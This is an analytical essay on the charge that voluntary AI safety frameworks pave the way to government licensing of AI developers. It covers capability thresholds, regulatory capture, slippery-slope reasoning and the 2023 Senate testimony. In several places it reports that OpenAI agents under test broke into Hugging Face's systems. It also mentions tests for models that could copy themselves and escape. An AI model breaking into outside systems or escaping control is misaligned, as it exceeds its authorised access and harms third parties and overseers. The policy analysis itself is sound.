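# The charge that voluntary AI safety frameworks are a stepping stone to licensing

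## What are voluntary AI safety frameworks, and what would count as licensing?

A voluntary AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models says what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and most other large developers now have one. No law required these early documents. Critics of AI regulation, among them investors and "accelerationists" (people who want AI development to go faster), argue that the frameworks make it easier to introduce licensing, meaning a rule that nobody may build or release an advanced model until a government agency approves. Their suspicion has some basis, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Congress in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models. Whether the critics are right depends on what legislatures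 have done since and on what counts as a licence, because people use the word for very different rules.

### What a framework contains

The idea came from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Twenty companies have promised one, sixteen of them at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four since.

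Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company treats it as a severe danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most problems people complain about in AI, such as bias or bad advice, are far less severe, and OpenAI deals with them outside the framework.

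The company runs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools, and treats the score as a lower bound on what a determined user could get out of it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", which are meant to give the company some warning before a model reaches the dangerous level.

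A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. Some work against misuse, for instance training the model to refuse, filtering questions and answers, or limiting who gets access. Others keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The last ingredient is a promise to hold back if the safeguards are not ready, and here the companies agree less. METR found safeguards for deployment in all twelve frameworks, but conditions for halting deployment in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both. (The count predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.)

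OpenAI's rule for cyberattacks is an example of the if-then form. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The company must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level.

OpenAI first had to use this rule in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development, and was pausing internal work on Astra that lacked stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the company's own framework. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level and that the new safeguards were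 good enough for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

So the promise had some effect, though it is hard to say how much of the delay it caused. OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some of its training to an incident in July, when OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI judged the safeguards itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

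### What "voluntary" means in law

A framework is voluntary in that the company had no legal duty to write it, chose its contents, and can change it. Breaking it is not in itself an offence. A company might still face a claim under general laws against deception if it lied to customers or investors about its safety practices, but not for openly announcing a weaker policy.

Companies often announce changes to their frameworks. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026. For example, in October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months. There may have been good reasons for this change (Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed tests), but Anthropic did not need outside approval to make it.

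Larger changes followed the same pattern. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The February 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to follow alone.

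OpenAI's framework has a clause for the same worry. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier statement that it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI started rewriting the framework once models began to reach the top thresholds. A company with a government licence could not rewrite the licence's conditions like this.

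The word "voluntary" fits these frameworks less well now that some jurisdictions have laws about them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate "Frontier Governance Framework" to explain how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union, while its Preparedness Framework still includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles some of its legal obligations in separate documents. A company's safety commitments can therefore be partly voluntary and partly required by law, and the same commitment may be legally binding in one jurisdiction but not in another.

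### The four parts of a licence

Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority has approved it. In the United States, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA applies a standard set by law, which requires evidence that the drug is safe and that it works. It can refuse approval, or withdraw it later if the evidence changes.

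Without the power to refuse applicants, licensing would amount to filling in a form, much like registering an ordinary company. The founders file a name, an address and a list of directors, and the registrar adds the company to the register if the papers are in order, without judging whether the business is a good idea. A register of AI developers would work the same way. The government would know who was training which models but would have no power to refuse permission.

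Audit and liability differ from licensing too. An auditor compares a company's conduct with some standard and reports the result. A bad report may embarrass the company or give a regulator grounds to act, but the auditor cannot forbid anything. Liability mostly applies once a company has caused harm and a court orders it to pay. The prospect of paying may well make companies careful, but each company still decides whether to run the risk.

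Real laws mix these tools. A licensing agency can demand audits, and the maker of an approved drug can still face lawsuits. So an audit requirement does not by itself make a bill a licensing bill, and a bill can create a licence without using the word.

By this definition, a safety framework looks a lot like a private licence. At OpenAI's Critical level, development stops by default until a designated group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the group can refuse to let it continue. Only a public authority is missing, since the company reviews its own case. This resemblance is a reason to take the critics' charge seriously, because a legislature that wanted a licensing law would find many of the procedures already drafted. But it is weak evidence that such a law will follow. Makers of ordinary software also hold back a release until their own testers approve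 it, and governments have mostly not intervened.

### A scale from promise to permission

Several kinds of rule fall between a company's promise and a government licence, and much of the dispute over AI bills is about which kind a given bill contains.

| Level | Rule | Who sets the safety standard | What happens to a new model if the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Voluntary promise | The company | The company may release it |
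| 1 | Duty to publish and report | The company | The company may release it, once it has made the required disclosures |
| 2 | Duty to follow one's own published plan | The company, which must then keep to it | The company may release it if its plan allows |
| 3 | Duty to meet a standard set by law or a regulator | A legislature, regulator or court | The company may release it, and answers for any breach |
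| 4 | Government power to block a model | The government | The company may release it |
| 5 | Approval required before training or release | The government | The model stays untrained or unreleased |

Level 1 covers registration and transparency duties, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting an accident. A company can meet a duty to publish a framework even if the framework is weak.

At level 2, the company still writes its own plan, but the plan becomes enforceable, so the company is no longer free to ignore it when it becomes inconvenient. Such a rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a prosecutor could later hold any specific commitment against them.

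At Level 3, the company no longer sets the standard. The standard may be detailed, like a list of required tests, or very general. A duty of care, which is a legal duty to take reasonable steps against harm, belongs here even though it names no particular steps, because a court or regulator decides what was reasonable, rather than the company.

The scale measures how much control a rule takes away from the developer, not how many developers it covers, so a level 5 rule might cover five companies and a level 1 rule thousands. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare rules that apply to particular uses of AI, to models above a certain size, and to companies above a certain size. They prefer the last, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research, partly because the computing power used to train a model has become a poor guide to what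 the model can do. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the usual size threshold. They add that their proposal is compatible with requirements of any strictness.

The levels also describe the law, and practice can differ from it. If developers routinely wait for officials' consent although no law requires it, the legal position is level 0 but the experience is closer to level 5. This is usually called de facto licensing.

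### Why the last step is different

Each step up to level 4 adds a burden or a threat, but a company that meets its duties can still release a model without asking permission, unless the government objects. At level 5, the company needs the government's approval before it can release the model.

This changes who has to do the work. To use a blocking power, officials must notice the model, gather evidence against it, and reach a decision that they may have to defend in court. Under a licence, the developer gathers the evidence and has to persuade the officials. If the agency is short of staff, models are still released under level 4 but have to wait for approval under level 5. The typical mistake with a blocking power is therefore failing to stop a dangerous model in time, while with a licence it is failing to get round to approving a useful one. A licence also puts the cost of applying on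 every developer it covers, including those whose models turn out to be harmless, whereas a blocking order affects only the developer of the model in question.

The line between a licence and a power to block is not perfectly sharp, as drug regulation again shows. An American company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application with the FDA and may begin after thirty days unless the agency puts the trial on hold. This works like a blocking power with a waiting period, whereas selling the drug requires the agency's explicit approval. A waiting period that officials could extend at will would amount to a licence, whatever the statute called it. A good test for any AI bill is therefore whether a developer may go ahead if the government never answers.

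### Licensing development and licensing release

A company can be required to have a licence to release an AI model or to develop one. With a release licence, the company can train a model and use it internally without permission, but needs permission before giving customers access. With a development licence, it needs permission before training begins, or before training continues past some point.

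The frameworks already draw a similar line. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release at the lower of its two thresholds, "High", and also requires safeguards during development at the higher one, "Critical". Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, not for internal use or further development.

The case for controlling development is that a model can do harm before its release, if thieves steal it or it acts on its own during testing. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so requiring a licence for release would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI itself has moved toward controls on training. In August 2026 it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller ones, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In September, OpenAI's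 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. The company offered this as an early guideline for good practice and did not ask for licensing.

Development, however, is much harder to license well. An authority that licenses release can test a finished model, but one that licenses training has to rule on a model that does not exist yet or exists only in part. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to establish during training. The authority would probably rely on a proxy such as the planned amount of computing power, which has the weaknesses that o1-mini exposed. Licensing training would also interfere much more with a company's daily work,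 because training runs fail and restart all the time and the law would have to say which restarts need a new permission.

For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the power to block a model is useful mainly before release. If an agency withdraws its approval of a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can switch it off. Withdrawing approval of an open-weight model does little once people have downloaded the weights, because their copies keep working. A government that wants to block the release of such a model therefore needs to know about it in advance.

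## Who says the frameworks lead to licensing, and how does the argument run?

Most of the people who make this charge invest in AI start-ups, write for free-market outlets or defend open-source AI. They worry about regulatory capture, in which established firms shape regulation to serve their own interests, often by burdening rivals. They have mostly attacked AI companies' lobbying or particular bills, and have said much less about the companies' safety frameworks. The full argument from frameworks to licensing is therefore partly a reconstruction from several critics' statements.

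### The critics

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made an early version of the capture charge in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay the firm published in June 2023. He warned of chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, reports that he repeated the point on a podcast and that a spokesperson for his firm would not say which companies he meant.

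Andreessen also wrote that "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability", but he was writing about online speech, not licensing. He claimed that once a rule against the very worst content exists, agencies and activists demand more and more censorship.

Anjney Midha, a partner at the same firm, focused on one bill, California's SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) called it "blatant regulatory capture". He argued that big technology companies have the lawyers and lobbyists to shape the bill's definitions, while start-ups and academics do not. He also expected the bill to set a precedent for other states.

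The most public quarrel came in October 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

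Clark's essay was milder on policy than this suggests. In it, he asked AI companies to be transparent about what they are building and to listen to people's concerns, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

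Some critics have no obvious stake in Anthropic's failure. Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could produce an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). From the open-source side, Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing of models would concentrate power. Masnick (2026) criticised Anthropic's position on open-weight models after the company did not sign an industry letter defending them, which OpenAI and Google eventually signed.

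### Frameworks or bills?

Andreessen's essay, Midha's interview and Sacks's post do not mention any company's safety framework. Andreessen and Howard wrote before the first one appeared, so they could hardly have mentioned one. Midha objected to duties that a legislature would impose, and Sacks objected to Anthropic's warnings and its influence on state politics. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) uses the phrase "a licensing system in disguise" to refer to the federal government's testing of new models.

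Critics of the companies' own safety practices tend to fear the opposite outcome, that regulation will be too weak. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that evaluations, benchmarks and alignment techniques help companies steer regulators from mandatory rules towards voluntary standards. Some safety advocates have made a similar complaint about scaling policies, saying that a law modelled on them would let companies keep building larger models indefinitely.

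Andreessen and the critics on the other side mean nearly opposite things by "regulatory capture". He means that large AI companies are using fears about safety to get strict rules, while the critics mean that the companies are using safety work to avoid them. Both claims could be true, of different companies or in different years. But evidence that a company wants to influence regulation is consistent with both claims, so it does not show that the company wants licensing.

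### The argument in five premises

Put together in its strongest form, the charge goes like this:

1. The companies that wrote the frameworks want licensing.
2. Their frameworks supply the template for it, with definitions of dangerous capabilities, tests for them, and a rule that work stops until someone approves the safeguards.
3. Legislators copy the template into law, at first as a mild duty to publish a framework or to follow it.
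4. The copied duties tighten, step by step, until a developer needs permission.
5. Established firms gain, because they can afford the process and new rivals cannot.

The argument depends mostly on its three middle premises: the frameworks supply a template, legislators copy it, and the resulting law becomes stricter. If these hold, licensing follows regardless of what the companies wanted or who profits. The companies' wishes make the process more likely, and the gains to established firms are why the critics object.

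An argument like this can be worth worrying about even if one of its steps will probably fail. If each of the three middle premises had a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be about 34 percent. At those odds, a person who thinks licensing would be a disaster might reasonably oppose a framework law, but could not reasonably call licensing inevitable.

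### Bootleggers and Baptists

The critics take their explanation of why companies would ask for regulation from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed that regulation lasts longest when two groups support it for different reasons. In his example, Baptists make the moral argument for banning Sunday liquor sales because they think drinking is wrong, while bootleggers support the ban because they profit when their legal competitors close for the day.

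Yandle applied the theory to AI himself, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He accepted that Sam Altman's request for a licensing agency might be altruistic, but pointed out that a sheltered market could also give OpenAI a first-mover advantage, because the company would help write the standards for everyone else. The sincerity of many AI safety advocates therefore does not answer the charge. The theory predicts that there will be sincere advocates, since bootleggers would persuade nobody on their own.

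Licensing has sometimes benefited established firms. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that once decided which American airlines could fly which routes. In forty years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Andreessen's preferred example, the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, is weaker. He observes that the biggest banks are much larger now than in 2008, but they might have grown without the law.

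The theory explains who supports a rule better than it predicts how strict the rule will become. A bootlegger benefits from any rule that costs rivals more than it costs him. A large AI company might get that benefit from a reporting duty that requires a compliance department, without the risk that an agency refuses to approve its next model.

### When a slippery-slope argument is sound

The claim that mild duties will lead to a permission requirement is a slippery-slope argument. The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks it is a mistake to dismiss such arguments out of hand, as many people do. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) uses the term for any situation in which a decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will later take a decision B, which you oppose. The risk depends on whether voters, legislators and judges are likely to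 draw a line between A and B, not on whether a clear line is possible.

A sound slippery-slope argument has to name the mechanism by which the first step changes the odds of the second. Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration leads to gun confiscation. He lists six ways this could happen and finds only two fairly plausible. Registration lets the government know where the guns are, which makes confiscation easier, and it may also give the police legal grounds to search the homes of registered owners. Confiscation eventually followed registration in England, Australia and New York City, but Volokh concedes that nobody can be sure the registers helped cause it.

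He uses a made-up vote to show how lower costs can produce a slippery slope without changing anyone's values. A city is considering police cameras on its street lamps. Twenty percent of voters oppose cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. In each pro-camera group, 30 percent will vote no because of the expense. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore gets 42 percent and fails, while one for plain cameras gets 56 percent and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about expense disappears, and face recognition passes with 60 percent. The voters who wanted only plain cameras helped bring about the result they most dislike.

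The equivalent in AI policy would be legislators who like the idea of licensing but doubt that any agency could run it. If frameworks and framework laws removed that doubt, these legislators might switch sides. The argument holds only if there are enough of them to swing a vote. If most opponents object to licensing in principle, making it easier to run changes little.

Volokh's analysis is also difficult to apply to safety frameworks because the first steps he describes are government decisions, whereas a company adopts a framework without a vote. This weakens the mechanisms that depend on the authority of law. People may assume that a rule is justified because a legislature passed it, but they have less reason to think so of a company's policy. The mechanisms that depend on cost are weakened less, because a well-designed test is just as useful to a regulator whoever wrote it.

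### How a framework could make licensing likelier

A legislature drafting a licensing law could take definitions and thresholds from the frameworks, such as OpenAI's description of a Critical cyber capability. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* gives a reason to expect such copying. It argues that lawmakers under public pressure lack expertise, so they turn to the firms they mean to regulate, and those firms often end up writing the rules.

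One example is Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, which leaked in the autumn of 2026. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to know what its proposals could look like in bill form, so it had written a draft and shared it with a few congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The draft came from Anthropic's proposals for federal legislation, not its safety framework, but it shows how quickly a company's ideas can reach legislators as bill text.

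Legislators who want to license AI, however, can draw on existing licensing systems instead of relying on the companies. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites aircraft certification, staged drug approval and nuclear plant rules as tested patterns for an AI licence. These systems already show how an agency grants and refuses permission. The frameworks can add the part specific to AI, mainly the capability thresholds and the tests.

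Testing also requires trained evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of comments on one developer's legislative blueprint, notes that the blueprint assumes a new industry of private assessors, but that with roughly five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. In either case, having trained evaluators would remove one of the main practical obstacles to licensing, the lack of people to judge applications. The evaluators would also have an interest in more mandatory testing. Volokh describes this as a separate mechanism, in which a new programme creates employees and beneficiaries who lobby for its growth.

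Some supporters of AI regulation want governments to build this capacity. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting rules that let governments develop expertise in frontier AI, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Supporters see these measures as sensible preparation, but an opponent of licensing could fairly reply that they also make a licence easier to introduce.

An existing rule can also make the next one politically easier to adopt. Volokh explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects* that a total handgun ban looks like a large step when no ban exists, but a less extreme one after a legislature has banned small, cheap handguns. Similarly, requiring developers to get approval might look moderate once the law requires every large developer to publish and follow a framework.

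A weak rule can create pressure for a stricter one. Volokh gives the example of voters who would prefer no marijuana ban but, once one exists, dislike seeing people flout it and so vote for strict enforcement. Something similar could happen if companies wrote vague frameworks to satisfy the law, or kept loosening them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and cites the record of the companies' own frameworks as evidence of the consequences. On this account, the frameworks make stricter law more likely by disappointing people rather than by serving as a template for it.

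An accident could speed all of this up, because legislators in a hurry are likely to use whatever text is ready. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) called for mandatory vetting of frontier models before release. Sexton, who works at the think tank Third Way, argued that dangerous capabilities, especially in cyberattacks, are no longer theoretical, and that the United States has long regulated products that affect health and safety. Neither point depends on the companies' frameworks. After a serious accident, Congress would probably face demands for action even without the frameworks, though they might affect how fast it acted and what it wrote.

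### The replies

Defenders of framework laws can answer that every step towards licensing needs a new political decision. A legislature that requires companies to publish their plans has not agreed to anything else, and opponents can fight an approval requirement when someone proposes it. This is true, but Volokh has a good response. The people who decide later are not the people who decide now, so a moderate who supports the first step cannot promise that others will stop there. The defenders' answer is stronger where licensing faces obstacles besides a vote. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* warns that an AI licence could face challenges under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. If courts would strike down a bad licensing scheme, its opponents have less to fear from a transparency law.

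Another reply is that a company's motive does not show what effect its framework has had. Altman's request in 2023 is good evidence that OpenAI wanted licensing then, but not that it still does, or that its framework has moved any legislature towards licensing. Andreessen himself wrote that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". The reaction to Anthropic's leaked bill also fits badly with the idea that the companies are seeking strict control. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised revisions. A company that wanted licensing would have little reason to weaken the government's power to stop a model.

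Volokh thinks it can be rational to oppose even modest proposals from a group that also supports drastic ones, unless the modest proposal is clearly very good. By that rule, an opponent of licensing had some reason in 2024 to be suspicious of any AI bill that OpenAI supported. But the rule is advice on how to vote when the future is uncertain, and following it does not make licensing any more likely.

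The critics also have commercial interests. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which would bear some of the costs of regulation, and in 2023 he sat on the board of Meta, which was releasing open-weight models. Yandle's theory applies to deregulation too, since people who sincerely believe in open technology can provide cover for investors who want lower costs. These interests don't refute the critics, just as OpenAI's interests don't prove them right. They mostly mean that neither side's account of the other's motives should count for much.

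### What would confirm or refute each premise

Each premise makes a claim about the world that documents and events can support or undermine.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The companies want licensing | Recent draft bills, lobbying records or internal papers that ask for government approval before training or release | Companies lobby against approval powers, or draft bills without them |
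| The frameworks supply the template | A licensing bill uses thresholds or tests that appeared first in a company's framework | Licensing bills rely on drug, aviation or export law, or on thresholds that officials wrote |
| Legislators copy it | Sponsors name the frameworks as their source, or drafts reproduce their wording | Legislators write similar duties where no developer has a framework |
| The copied duties tighten into permission | A legislature amends a framework law to require approval, and cites its experience with the earlier duty | Framework laws stay the same or loosen over several years, or licensing comes first in places without them |
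| Established firms gain | Fewer new developers enter the market after the law, and small firms pay more in proportion to their size | The law exempts small firms, the largest bear most of the cost, and new rivals keep appearing |

The order of events will often be misleading, because when AI models suddenly become more dangerous, companies tend to strengthen their frameworks and governments tend to write new rules at about the same time. The rules might look like a result of the frameworks when both are a response to the models. Officials can also impose something close to licensing without relying on the frameworks. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models, which required neither a framework law nor a vote in Congress.

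## Who proposed licensing AI developers in 2023, and what were the objections?

Most of the evidence that AI companies want licensing dates from 2023, when several people in the industry publicly asked for it. Sam Altman made the best-known request on May 16 at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He stated the idea in both stronger and weaker terms, and critics tend to quote the strongest.

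### Altman's proposal

Altman was cautious in writing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. Because he wrote "or", he could have been asking only for registration, which is much milder than licensing because it gives the government no power to refuse.

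Altman left registration out of his spoken opening remarks, which Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, quotes as suggesting "a combination of licensing and testing requirements". Senator Lindsey Graham then compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said, "We've been calling for this."

Altman was most specific when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the licence. He would also write safety standards, including tests a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Finally, he would require audits by independent experts. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer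 such rules. Altman replied that he loved his current job, and OpenAI offered to recommend other people.

This is level 5 on the scale from promise to permission, and it covers development as well as release. But Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the scheme only for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for what models could do in 2023. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects, and said that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He thought computing power would be the easiest threshold to use but preferred a list of capabilities. His two examples were a model that can manipulate people's beliefs and one that can help create new biological agents. OpenAI's current safety framework covers biological dangers, but persuasion is not among its three areas.

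These exemptions seem to count against the charge of regulatory capture, since a company that wanted to burden small rivals would be unlikely to ask Congress to exempt them. But a rival would lose its exemption once its models became good enough to threaten OpenAI's. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that having only a few companies at the frontier has some benefits, because regulators have fewer to watch, though he added that consumers need a choice. The testimony therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI also wanted protection from competitors.

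### The other witnesses and the senators

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience who often criticises the AI industry, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a company offers a product to a hundred million people. The developer would have to argue that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would check the argument. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them. In Bruce Yandle's terms, Marcus was more of a Baptist (who supports regulation on moral grounds) than a bootlegger (who profits from it), since he had no frontier model to protect. He warned the senators about regulatory capture, describing a regime in which "nothing really happens" except that the paperwork keeps small companies out.

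Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men. She wanted existing regulators to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections. When Graham asked whether the tools should need a licence, she answered "some of them potentially, yes", but she did not think the country needed a new agency.

The senators also disagreed, but not along party lines. Graham, a Republican, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, both wanted an agency, and Welch said he had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology by itself. Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover something as vast as AI. Josh Hawley objected that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said Congress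 could create ten new agencies and the companies would still outmaneuver them if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

The objection that licensing could lead to regulatory capture was raised from the start, and the senator who pressed it hardest co-wrote a licensing proposal four months later.

### Microsoft, academics and the Senate framework

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, echoed Altman's message shortly after the hearing, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Microsoft published a blueprint for governing AI that month. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list the blueprint among the proposals for an explicit licensing regime. The proposals differed in whether they covered developing a model, deploying one or running a large data centre.

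Jason Matheny, who led the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wanted licences for a different reason, national security. He worried that rival countries could use the models that companies were releasing openly. He wanted the government to be able to say that models above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world". His argument would apply even if OpenAI had no commercial interest in licensing.

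The most careful proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), came out in July. It was written by 24 people from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. It recommended standards for developers and ways for regulators to see what developers are doing. As ways to make companies comply, it considered voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that can punish violations, and licences.

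"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, argued that licences make sense only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. Requiring one for the models of 2023, it said, might have been excessive. If governments did license development, they could ask for protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. As precedents for controlling something before it reaches the public, the paper cited experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate to fly, and dangerous germs and toxins, whose holders must register with the US government and accept inspections.

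Anderljung and colleagues supported the path from voluntary frameworks to regulation that critics fear. They wrote that self-regulation often serves "as the foundation for other regulatory approaches", and they hoped developers would try out safety practices that could grow into standards and eventually into legal requirements. Those binding standards need not include a licence, which Anderljung and colleagues would add only if the danger turned out to be great enough and milder rules failed.

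Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework for an AI law in September 2023. It called for licences administered by an independent oversight body and for a right to sue, which Hawley had suggested at the hearing. The two senators later turned to narrower legislation.

All these proposals came before Anthropic's first scaling policy, except the senators', which came in the same month. They were modelled on the regulation of nuclear plants, drugs and aircraft, so the idea of licensing AI cannot have come from the companies' frameworks. More likely, the frameworks and the licensing proposals drew on the same ideas. In his answer to Kennedy, Altman had already proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities and barring the release of any that failed. The frameworks kept these parts but left out the government agency.

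### The case for a licence

The main argument for licensing is that punishment comes too late for some kinds of harm. Fining a company after thieves copy its model does not recover the model. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, which Meta shared with selected researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted the weights on public websites. A licence for development could have required better security before Meta trained the model, but a licence for public release would have had less effect because Meta did not intend one.

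Licensing also changes what companies do long before they apply. Carpenter, a political scientist and FDA historian, and Ezell point out that a regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would gather on its own, so the company runs more tests. Most of the cost of drug regulation comes from these tests, not the FDA's decision. A company with several products in development also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because its future profits depend on later approvals. This incentive should be strong for AI developers, since they release new models frequently.

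Finally, the power to refuse approval improves the tests, because a company that needs approval will follow the regulator's instructions on how to run them. An agency that can only ask for results has less influence over how the company runs the tests.

The public seemed open to the idea. Anderljung and colleagues cite a poll from January 2022 in which 52 percent supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey that put support at 70 percent. Questions like these rarely mention the costs, so the numbers probably overstate how many people would support an actual bill.

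Licensing depends on officials being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. If they can't, a licence delays both kinds and gives the public false confidence in the models that pass.

### The case against

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, published an early rebuttal, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, in June 2023. They compare licensing with nuclear non-proliferation because only approved companies could build the most advanced models. They argue that governments could not enforce such a rule and that it would mainly benefit the companies already in the lead.

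These two objections can both be true, even though a licence that nobody can enforce seems unlikely to keep out competitors. The rule might bind only people who obey the law. An American start-up with investors and an office would have to apply, while a criminal group or a foreign laboratory would not. How bad this would be depends on how cheaply someone can train a dangerous model in secret. As long as the most capable models need enormous data centres, a government has a decent chance of finding out who is training them. The enforcement objection gets stronger as it costs less to reach a given level of capability.

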